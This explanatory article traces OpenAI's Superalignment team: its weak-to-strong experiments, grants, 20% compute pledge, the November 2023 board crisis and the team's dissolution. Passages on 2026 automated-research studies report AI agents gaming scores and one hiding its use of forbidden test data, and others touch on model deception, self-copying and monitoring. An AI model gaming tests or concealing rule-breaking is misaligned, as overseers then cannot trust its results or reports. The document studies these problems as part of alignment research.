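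| **Chess puzzles** | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | A chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one |
| **Reward modelling**, predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without the human preferences, which added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

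With the confidence method, GPT-4 performed nearly at GPT-3.5's level on the language tasks, although its supervisor was only at GPT-2's level. But no method worked consistently on all three kinds of task. The students did worst at reward modelling, the task closest to how OpenAI aligns its chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques, and called their methods proofs of concept.

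### Why the results may be too optimistic

A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If people supervise it, it may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did.

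Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method. The good results on language tasks therefore depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy. Nobody will give a superhuman model its supervisor's answers so directly, so the true figure probably lies between these extremes, but the experiment doesn't show where.

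Students sometimes copied mistakes even without this help. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the right moment would have helped, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers. For a task that no human can judge, they would have no correct answers, so they could neither find that moment nor calculate a PGR. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warned against training too long on weak labels. It found that the student's performance is limited by the supervisor's accuracy and by how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy.

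The large models had also learned from human-written text that probably included human-level answers to many of these questions. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to bring out, because no text contains it. One smaller experiment was encouraging on this point. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised stronger vision models that had learned from images without labels, and those models still recovered about half the gap.

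Burns and colleagues also listed the wider plan's assumptions: that a model fresh from its initial training would not already be deceiving people, that AI would improve gradually enough to leave time for the work, and that moderately superhuman models would be enough to finish it. They did not think these assumptions were necessarily valid.

### Grants and two later papers

OpenAI also funded outside work on the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, announced a $10 million grant programme on 14 December 2023, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. OpenAI funded it in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could receive a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and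 half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

Two of the programme's best-known papers appeared only in mid-2024, after OpenAI had closed the team that May. One, from the team's interpretability group, was *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). Leike had told Filan that single neurons were probably the wrong thing to study, because each seemed to respond to many different concepts. Gao and colleagues instead trained a second network to reconstruct GPT-4's internal activity from a small number of "features" at a time, chosen from 16 million. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Many features in large networks of this kind never switch on, but Gao and colleagues reduced the share of these dead features to 7% in their largest network, compared with up to 90% in tests without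 their improvements.

They then replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with its reconstruction from the features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although the same reconstruction scored a seemingly near-perfect 98.2% on a more common measure. The features evidently left out much of what makes GPT-4 better than a model trained with far less compute, so a safety check based on them could miss a problem in the part left out.

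The other paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), tested scalable oversight by training models to criticise code. Evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

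This is better evidence for the plan than the 2022 experiment on summaries, because models had made the errors naturally. Code is still a favourable case, because programmers can usually check whether a reported bug is real, whereas alignment researchers often can't agree on whether an argument is sound.

### The trust needed before handing over the work

OpenAI had conceded in 2022 that a model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. Filan pressed Leike on this point, because such a model would have to plan towards a goal and understand very well how an AI might deceive people. He asked what OpenAI would have left to solve if it could make that model trustworthy.

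Leike replied that a model might become useful before it became dangerous, and that researchers could test for this by comparing its skill at research with its ability to tell consistent lies or copy itself off the company's computers. He also thought the system would not need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, and people could judge each suggestion. This might make the system less capable than one trained to pursue a whole project, but OpenAI could accept that because the system would not have to compete with other companies' products.

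Leike also thought that much would remain to be solved. The first automated researcher would only have to be safe at alignment research, while a superintelligence would have to be safe at everything. The first system would work out how to align a slightly better one, which would then do the same for the next. Eventually this might lead to methods very different from today's, perhaps including mathematical guarantees.

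Filan was not fully persuaded that the tasks could stay small. Choosing the next experiment well seems to require thinking about the whole project, and automating 99.9% of the work would mean automating that choice too. Leike said the model's instructions could include the broader aim while training still rewarded one step at a time. That would reduce the incentive to scheme over long periods, but it depends on people recognising good steps.

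*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, disputes this point. It argues that even if the automated researchers are not scheming, their research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

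Combining evidence creates another problem. Suppose that each of three safety tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If three tests each have a 0.1 chance of missing a flaw and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.001. If they share the same blind spot, the chance is 0.1, a hundred times higher. Tests designed by copies of one model would be more likely to share a blind spot than tests designed by three separate groups of people. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but in alignment the first sign of it could be a dangerous system already in use.

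In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that researchers would be able to read and understand a human-level system's work, because alignment is their own field. He also conceded that his group had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite spending much of 2025 on them. His argument about human-level systems is in tension with the 2023 paper, in which he and his colleagues expected the first automated researcher to be superhuman in important respects. If they were right, people would be unable to follow some of the system's work from the start.

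The best argument for going ahead anyway is that not automating alignment research may be worse. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) points out that AI could greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on a few slow humans. Carlsmith accepts that automation could fail in many ways but still thinks people should try "extremely hard" to make it work.

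### Alignment research by AI in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave AI agents the problem from the team's own experiment, which was to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

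The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another promising one failed on code. When the researchers tried a top method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right, so it could ignore the weak supervisor.

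Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems, consisting of ten known faults such as deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and learned from one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

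The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, including some in which an agent had hidden its use of forbidden test data.

People chose the faults and the tests in both studies, so the agents always had a score to improve. Much practical alignment work is of this kind, and GPT-4 could do far less of it in 2023. But it does not include the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as whether a good score means that a model is safe. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that current models are not aligned well enough to take over the research, citing their dishonesty and gaming of tests.

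OpenAI still wants to build an automated researcher, and says it could work on alignment as well as on making models more capable. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

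OpenAI now hopes to have the full automated researcher by March 2028, nearly two years after Leike had wanted Superalignment's to be mostly finished.

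## The pledge of 20% of compute

Superalignment's plan depended on compute even more than on staff, because Leike expected copies of an automated researcher to do most of the work. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It repeated the figure later in the announcement, adding "over the next four years" and giving the purpose as aligning superintelligence.

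Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who interviewed Leike that August, believed this was the best-resourced attempt yet to align superintelligence. Leike later told the New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool".

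### What the wording left open

"Secured to date" seems to mean compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it acquired later would not count. But a company can secure compute by signing a contract for chips that arrive two years later, and OpenAI did not say whether it was including such contracts. "Over the next four years" probably describes when OpenAI would hand over the compute, but Reuters took it to describe when OpenAI would acquire it. The Reuters report, published in the South China Morning Post as *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, said OpenAI would dedicate a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources", without mentioning that the pledge covered only compute secured to date.

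The recipient of the compute is just as unclear. In the short version of the pledge, "this effort" comes straight after the words "we're starting a new team", and most readers would take it to mean that team. In the longer version, OpenAI promised the compute to a research problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike was also inconsistent, telling Filan that the 20% would go "to this effort" and then, in the same sentence, rephrasing this as the effort of alignment.

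OpenAI also named no unit of measurement, no yearly schedule and nobody to check.

### Three schedules

Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, reported that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed three possibilities:

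- "20% each year for four years" gives the team 20 units a year, or 80 in all.
- "5% a year for four years" gives it 5 units a year, or 20 in all.
- A back-loaded schedule gives it "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of the compute in the fourth. With 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, the total is again 20.

OpenAI closed the team after about ten months. By then the team should have received nearly 17 units on the most generous schedule, about 4 on the even one, and less than 1 on the back-loaded one. Someone who believed in the back-loaded schedule could therefore say that OpenAI was keeping its pledge even if the team had almost no compute.

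Back-loading the compute made some sense because Leike's own plan called for the most compute at the end. He wanted to have mostly built the automated researcher by mid-2026 and then run it at scale for a year. But the team also had to find out by mid-2025 which techniques worked, and it could not do that with compute promised for 2027.

All three schedules assume a fixed base, and OpenAI's compute did not stay fixed. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes this as tripling every year. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so these figures probably understate the growth, since newer chips do more work for the same power. If the total starts at 100 units and triples each year, the team's share of it falls like this:

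| Year | OpenAI's total | "20% each year" | "5% a year" | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| **2** | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| **3** | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| **4** | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) |
| **All four** | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

The team would therefore have received at most 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years, under the most generous of the three schedules, and 0.5% under the other two.

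Friar's figures give a similar result. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. On the "5% a year" reading, the entire pledge amounts to running 0.04 gigawatts for a year, which is equivalent to running all of OpenAI's 2025 capacity for about eight days.

The pledge was expensive at the start and became cheaper every year. Friar says that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that the company would have gained customers faster with more. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion in 2023. If revenue was proportional to compute, a fifth of its compute corresponded to about $400 million a year. The estimate is crude, since OpenAI also used compute for research that earned nothing yet, but it shows why executives might have wanted to delay providing the compute.

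### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and between budgets researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

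The team still published its weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute became worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which the team lost Sutskever's influence. One said the trouble had existed from the start. If that person was right, OpenAI was already falling short of its pledge while Sutskever, its chief scientist, could still argue for the team.

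In passages that Zvi quotes from their April 2026 New Yorker article, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, so they should not count as ten separate witnesses. All of them were close to a team that had lost a dispute over resources, and people in that position tend to remember the requests that were refused. But Kahn's sources had a reason to keep quiet, because they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and their accounts are consistent with Leike's public complaint.

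### Two different bases

The two reports are easy to misread together, because Kahn compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had in July 2023, while Farrow and Marantz gave it as a share of the company's compute. If they meant the total at the time, converting one into the other requires knowing how much that total had grown:

$$\text{share of 2023 base} = \text{share of current total} \times \frac{\text{current total}}{\text{2023 base}}$$

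A team with 2% of the current total has 5% of the 2023 base only if the total has grown 2.5 times:

$$2\% \times 2.5 = 5\%$$

If the team had 2% of OpenAI's current compute, the total would need to have grown tenfold for that share to equal 20% of the base. If it had 1%, the total would need to have grown twentyfold. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute had grown 9.5 times by 2025, and the team closed in May 2024. Both ends of the New Yorker's range therefore put the team below 20% of the base, which supports Kahn's sources.

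The range less clearly contradicts the "5% a year" schedule. If OpenAI's compute was tripling steadily each year, it would have grown about 2.5 times in the ten months the team existed. A team that always had 2% of the total would have reached the equivalent of 5% of the base when it closed, and averaged about 3.3%. At 1% of the total, it would have averaged about half that. On these assumptions, OpenAI also fell short of the even schedule, though by much less than comparing "1 to 2%" with "20%" suggests. Only the back-loaded schedule fits the range easily, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI adopted one.

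### "Never realistic"

Leike took the problem to Murati. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, according to the New Yorker.

If Murati said this, it is strong evidence against the back-loaded schedule, because an executive who knew that most of the compute was due in the fourth year would have told Leike to wait. The readings that required less compute also seem realistic. Five units out of 100 is a modest research budget, and by the second year OpenAI had far more than 100. Murati's reported answer makes most sense if she, like Leike, understood the promise as about a fifth of the company's chips straight away, which would have been hard to deliver while ChatGPT was short of capacity.

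Zvi is especially angry about this exchange. OpenAI had proposed the figure itself, and people made decisions based on it before they heard that it was unrealistic. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI had used the announcement to recruit.

The complaint about old chips is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. But OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and by the following spring some of those chips were bound to be among its older ones. The researcher's remark matters more for measuring how much compute the team received. If an old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one, 30 hours on the old chip equal only 10 on the new one, so counting chip-hours would overstate the team's compute.

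### The restatement of 2024

In a letter of 22 July 2024 (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was. The senators cited both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article, but they made the question easier to answer by dropping the 2023 base and replacing superintelligence with AI safety in general.

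Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company was still keeping the promise and had always meant the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. NDTV (2024) reported that Altman then posted that OpenAI would, "as we said last july", give at least a fifth of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He did not say how much OpenAI had allocated so far.

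OpenAI had some basis for describing the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company." It had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and closing one team did not cancel its promise to work on the problem. But the 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had kept separate from its other safety work. The wider description includes all of that work, such as the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving out poison recipes and the tests Preparedness ran before a launch. OpenAI could therefore meet the wider pledge without devoting any additional compute to superintelligence alignment.

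Altman's wording also makes the pledge much larger if "the computing resources" means everything OpenAI has. 20% of the 4,000 units in the table is 800 units, forty times as much as "5% a year". He presumably did not intend this, since he said he was repeating the pledge of the previous July. But someone who read only the post would believe that OpenAI uses a fifth of its chips for safety.

### The 20% spent on monitoring

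The 20% figure appeared again in August 2026, when OpenAI described its new system for monitoring its most capable models. Constantin first described the compute this takes as "a fifth of the machine". A day later, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) described it more exactly, as about 20% on top of the compute used for the work the system covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

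OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. It said the amount varies widely by type of work. The monitoring requirement covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August 2026, it has also covered all other work in which Astra uses tools.

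Suppose that OpenAI uses 100 units of compute and that 30 of them go to inference under this kind of monitoring. The monitoring adds 6 units, and its share of the new total is

$$\frac{6}{106} \approx 5.7\%$$

Even if OpenAI monitored all 100 units, the extra 20 would make up one sixth of the new total of 120, which is still less than 20%.

The system also has a different purpose, which is to catch current models breaking into things they shouldn't. OpenAI built it after one of them had done so. Some of the methods resemble Superalignment's. The first stage checks a model's internal activity for warning signs, as the team had planned to do, and OpenAI may learn something from it about supervising more capable systems. But most of the compute goes to guarding models in use inside the company, not to research. All of it would count towards the pledge as Altman worded it in 2024, and perhaps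 a little would under the 2023 wording. None of it could make up for the compute that Superalignment lacked two years earlier.

### Records that would settle it

OpenAI keeps detailed records of where its chips go. In September 2026, it published data on how chip allocation changed after it moved Astra into more secure computing environments, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes. Within a week, allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Readers can calculate from these figures that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for Superalignment.

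An inventory of the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, with chips on order listed separately, would establish the total to which the 20% applied. Quarterly budgets from then on would show what each team received. They would need to include the flex requests that OpenAI granted and refused. They would also need to record the type of chip, so that an hour on the oldest cluster is not counted the same as an hour on the newest. A list of projects would let outsiders decide which were research on superintelligence and which were product safety.

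Planning documents from the spring and summer of 2023 would be the most revealing. If they contain a schedule with most of the compute in the fourth year, the team closed before most of its share was due, and OpenAI's failure was in not telling anyone. If they contain no schedule, Murati's reported remark is probably the best description of the pledge.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to fulfill the pledge under its narrower readings, and at its present size this would take only a small share of its resources. The board's Safety and Security Committee has the right to demand reports from the company and could ask for these records now.

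## The November 2023 board crisis and the end of Superalignment

Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, was also one of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 he and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Natasha McCauley and Helen Toner, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had chosen Sutskever to tell Altman. OpenAI announced, without giving an example, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job.

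OpenAI's employees rebelled, and within three days Sutskever had changed sides. He signed a staff letter threatening to quit unless the board, which still included him, resigned, and said he "deeply regrets" his role in ousting Altman (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman was back within five days. In a message OpenAI published on 29 November, he announced a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. He wrote that he felt "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, who was leaving the board, and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at the company.

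The heads of the other two safety teams ended the week in a stronger position. Altman listed Lilian Weng of Safety Systems among the leaders who could run OpenAI without him, and he welcomed back Aleksander Madry of Preparedness, who had left during the crisis. He also listed Leike, but Leike's co-leader, Sutskever, had just helped to fire Altman.

### What the directors meant by candour

The board did not say in its statement whether Altman's lack of candour related to safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's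 conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released only the summary, and many current and former employees told the New Yorker, in a passage Zvi quotes, that the lack of disclosure shocked them.

Some of those involved gave fuller accounts under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had compiled the evidence in a 52-page document at the board's request. He said that Altman set executives against one another, and that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley grouped the directors' concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders.

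This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. The directors could worry about safety without thinking a particular product was dangerous, because they relied on Altman for much of what they knew about safety. Mira Murati's testimony that he misinformed her about a safety review is an example of how safety concerns were connected to his candor. Sutskever's complaints, as Reuters reported them, were about how Altman treated executives and directors, not about the treatment of Superalignment.

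Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. He told the court that he and the board had stopped trusting each other and had disagreed sharply, and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after Superalignment closed, so his experience did not cover how the company had treated the team.

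Sutskever's testimony deserves some weight because it went against his financial interest. Although he now runs his own AI company, he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and his evidence could have helped Musk win damages from OpenAI.

The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours. It decided that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had been honest with the board or careful about safety. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

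### What the team lost in November

Sutskever remained an OpenAI employee until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. They said he had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving, contradicting some press reports that he was leading Superalignment remotely. Leike ran the team without him. In December, the team published its weak-to-strong experiments and opened its grant programme, although the researchers had probably done most of the work for both before the crisis.

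The same sources thought the team suffered more from losing Sutskever's influence than from losing his direction. As a co-founder, chief scientist and director, he was the only team member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for compute. The five who said the shortage grew worse after the crisis and the one who traced it to the team's beginning could both be right, but they differ about how much the crisis mattered.

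Leike's resignation posts support the five, because he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for "the past few months". But OpenAI's products also needed more and more chips during those months, so the leadership might have turned down more requests even if Sutskever had been there to make them. Separating the two causes would require comparing the refusals Superalignment received with those other research teams received over the same period.

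OpenAI announced that Sutskever had lost his board seat, but the effect on Superalignment is uncertain. Kahn's sources did not credit the old board with getting the team any compute. The best evidence that access to the board was useful comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, who gave some of the directors a memo in 2023 about OpenAI's poor security. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the board then apparently "hassled leadership about security". By the end of November, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had left the board, and D'Angelo was the only director who had been on it when Aschenbrenner shared the memo.

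OpenAI and the Superalignment team lost trust in each other. Aschenbrenner said that when OpenAI investigated him the following spring, a lawyer asked whether he and the team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. He had refused to sign the staff letter that Sutskever signed, and he named Leike as one of the two most senior people who had also refused. Only Aschenbrenner has described the lawyer's questions, but if his account is right, someone at OpenAI still had doubts about the whole team five months after Altman's return.

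Leike had his own reasons for distrust. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip venture, and many employees learned of the plan from that report. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". According to the New Yorker, Leike urged him in a message not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

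### The dismissals of April 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as The Information first reported. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov, one of the main contributors to the weak-to-strong paper, had moved from the safety team to AI reasoning. The Information did not establish what either man had leaked. The later public argument was about Aschenbrenner.

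By his account, Aschenbrenner had written down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and had sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given Superalignment a four-year deadline ending in 2027. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation, because he had not at first remembered who received the document.

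Aschenbrenner believed the security memo was the more important reason for his dismissal. He had received a formal warning for sharing it with directors. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo.

OpenAI denied this. In *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

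Both accounts could be true if OpenAI regarded the shared document as the offence and the earlier warning as a reason to punish it more severely. Whether he should have received the warning at all remains in dispute. He had told directors about a real weakness in a company they were responsible for overseeing. In early 2023 a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, and the executives told employees but not the public or the FBI.

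Aschenbrenner had an obvious grievance, but he also said he had turned down equity worth almost $1 million because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. He admitted he had not always been diplomatic, and said OpenAI would have been within its rights to part with him over their disagreements.

### Two resignations and about 25 reassignments

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, according to *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024). GPT-4o had launched the day before. Leike posted "I resigned" almost at once after Sutskever's announcement (Fortune, 2024).

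Sutskever and Leike explained their departures differently. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. On Friday, the day after his last day at the company, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point", according to CNN (2024). In his posts, he mainly objected that his team had struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

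Sutskever's parting words are hard to reconcile with what he said on the witness stand two years later. Polite farewells from OpenAI employees were weak evidence of their views at the time anyway, because the company's separation agreements forbade criticism and allowed it to take back their vested equity. Altman said that he had not known of the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. There is no evidence that it influenced Sutskever. In an October 2025 deposition, he gave a different reason for leaving, saying he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, CTech reported. He called the new company Safe Superintelligence.

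OpenAI closed the team on the day Leike published his reasons. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). The roughly 25 remaining members heard that OpenAI was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. These reports from May 2024 contradict The Mendocino Voice's summary of testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, which wrongly dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024.

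By late August, according to Fortune, Collin Burns, the first-named researcher on the weak-to-strong paper, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had left OpenAI. So had Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, who had written the 2022 alignment plan with Leike. With Sutskever and Izmailov also gone, OpenAI had lost many of the people who had worked on the plan and its main experiment.

### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on Saturday 18 May. They thanked him and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They said they had to keep raising the level of safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Since nobody can imagine every future scenario, they wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every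 step", along with strong security. They thought they could use evidence from real systems to decide how to proceed.

Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways of making later ones safe. The fuller text in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* is more balanced. Altman and Brockman promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", and listed scalable oversight, one of Superalignment's main subjects, among the problems to solve. They also said they would accept release delays caused by their safety standard.

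Superalignment did empirical work and had run its own experiments on GPT-4 and smaller models. It disagreed with a policy of close testing over what such tests can reveal. Altman and Brockman did not explain how a feedback loop would help once the people in it could not judge the results. OpenAI had founded the team to solve that problem.

They also did not respond in any detail to Leike's complaint about compute, or say why OpenAI no longer needed a team for research on the longest timescale.

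### Whether the crisis caused the closure

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months, six of them after the crisis. Sutskever's absence, the worsening shortage of compute and the questions about loyalty are consistent with the idea that Altman's return doomed the team. Aschenbrenner drew the same connection, telling Patel that after "the November board events" personnel and priorities changed, and that OpenAI decided not to keep its compute commitment.

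There is also good evidence that the trouble began earlier, including a direct statement from one of Kahn's sources. Murati reportedly told Leike that the pledge had never been realistic. If she was right, it was already unrealistic in July 2023, when Sutskever was still a director and on good enough terms with Altman to launch a team with his support. The evidence of bad faith concerns the compute, so Zvi overstates the case when he heads his discussion "Superalignment Was Always Fake". OpenAI paid about 25 people to do the research, let them experiment on its best model and funded outside grants a month after the crisis.

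Neither a shortage of compute nor the loss of a leader is enough to close a team, however. Safety Systems carried on under a new head after Weng left, and OpenAI could have looked for someone to replace Leike. Instead, it dispersed the staff within days, which suggests that its leaders no longer thought the control of superintelligence needed its own team. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had "decided to take things in a different direction".

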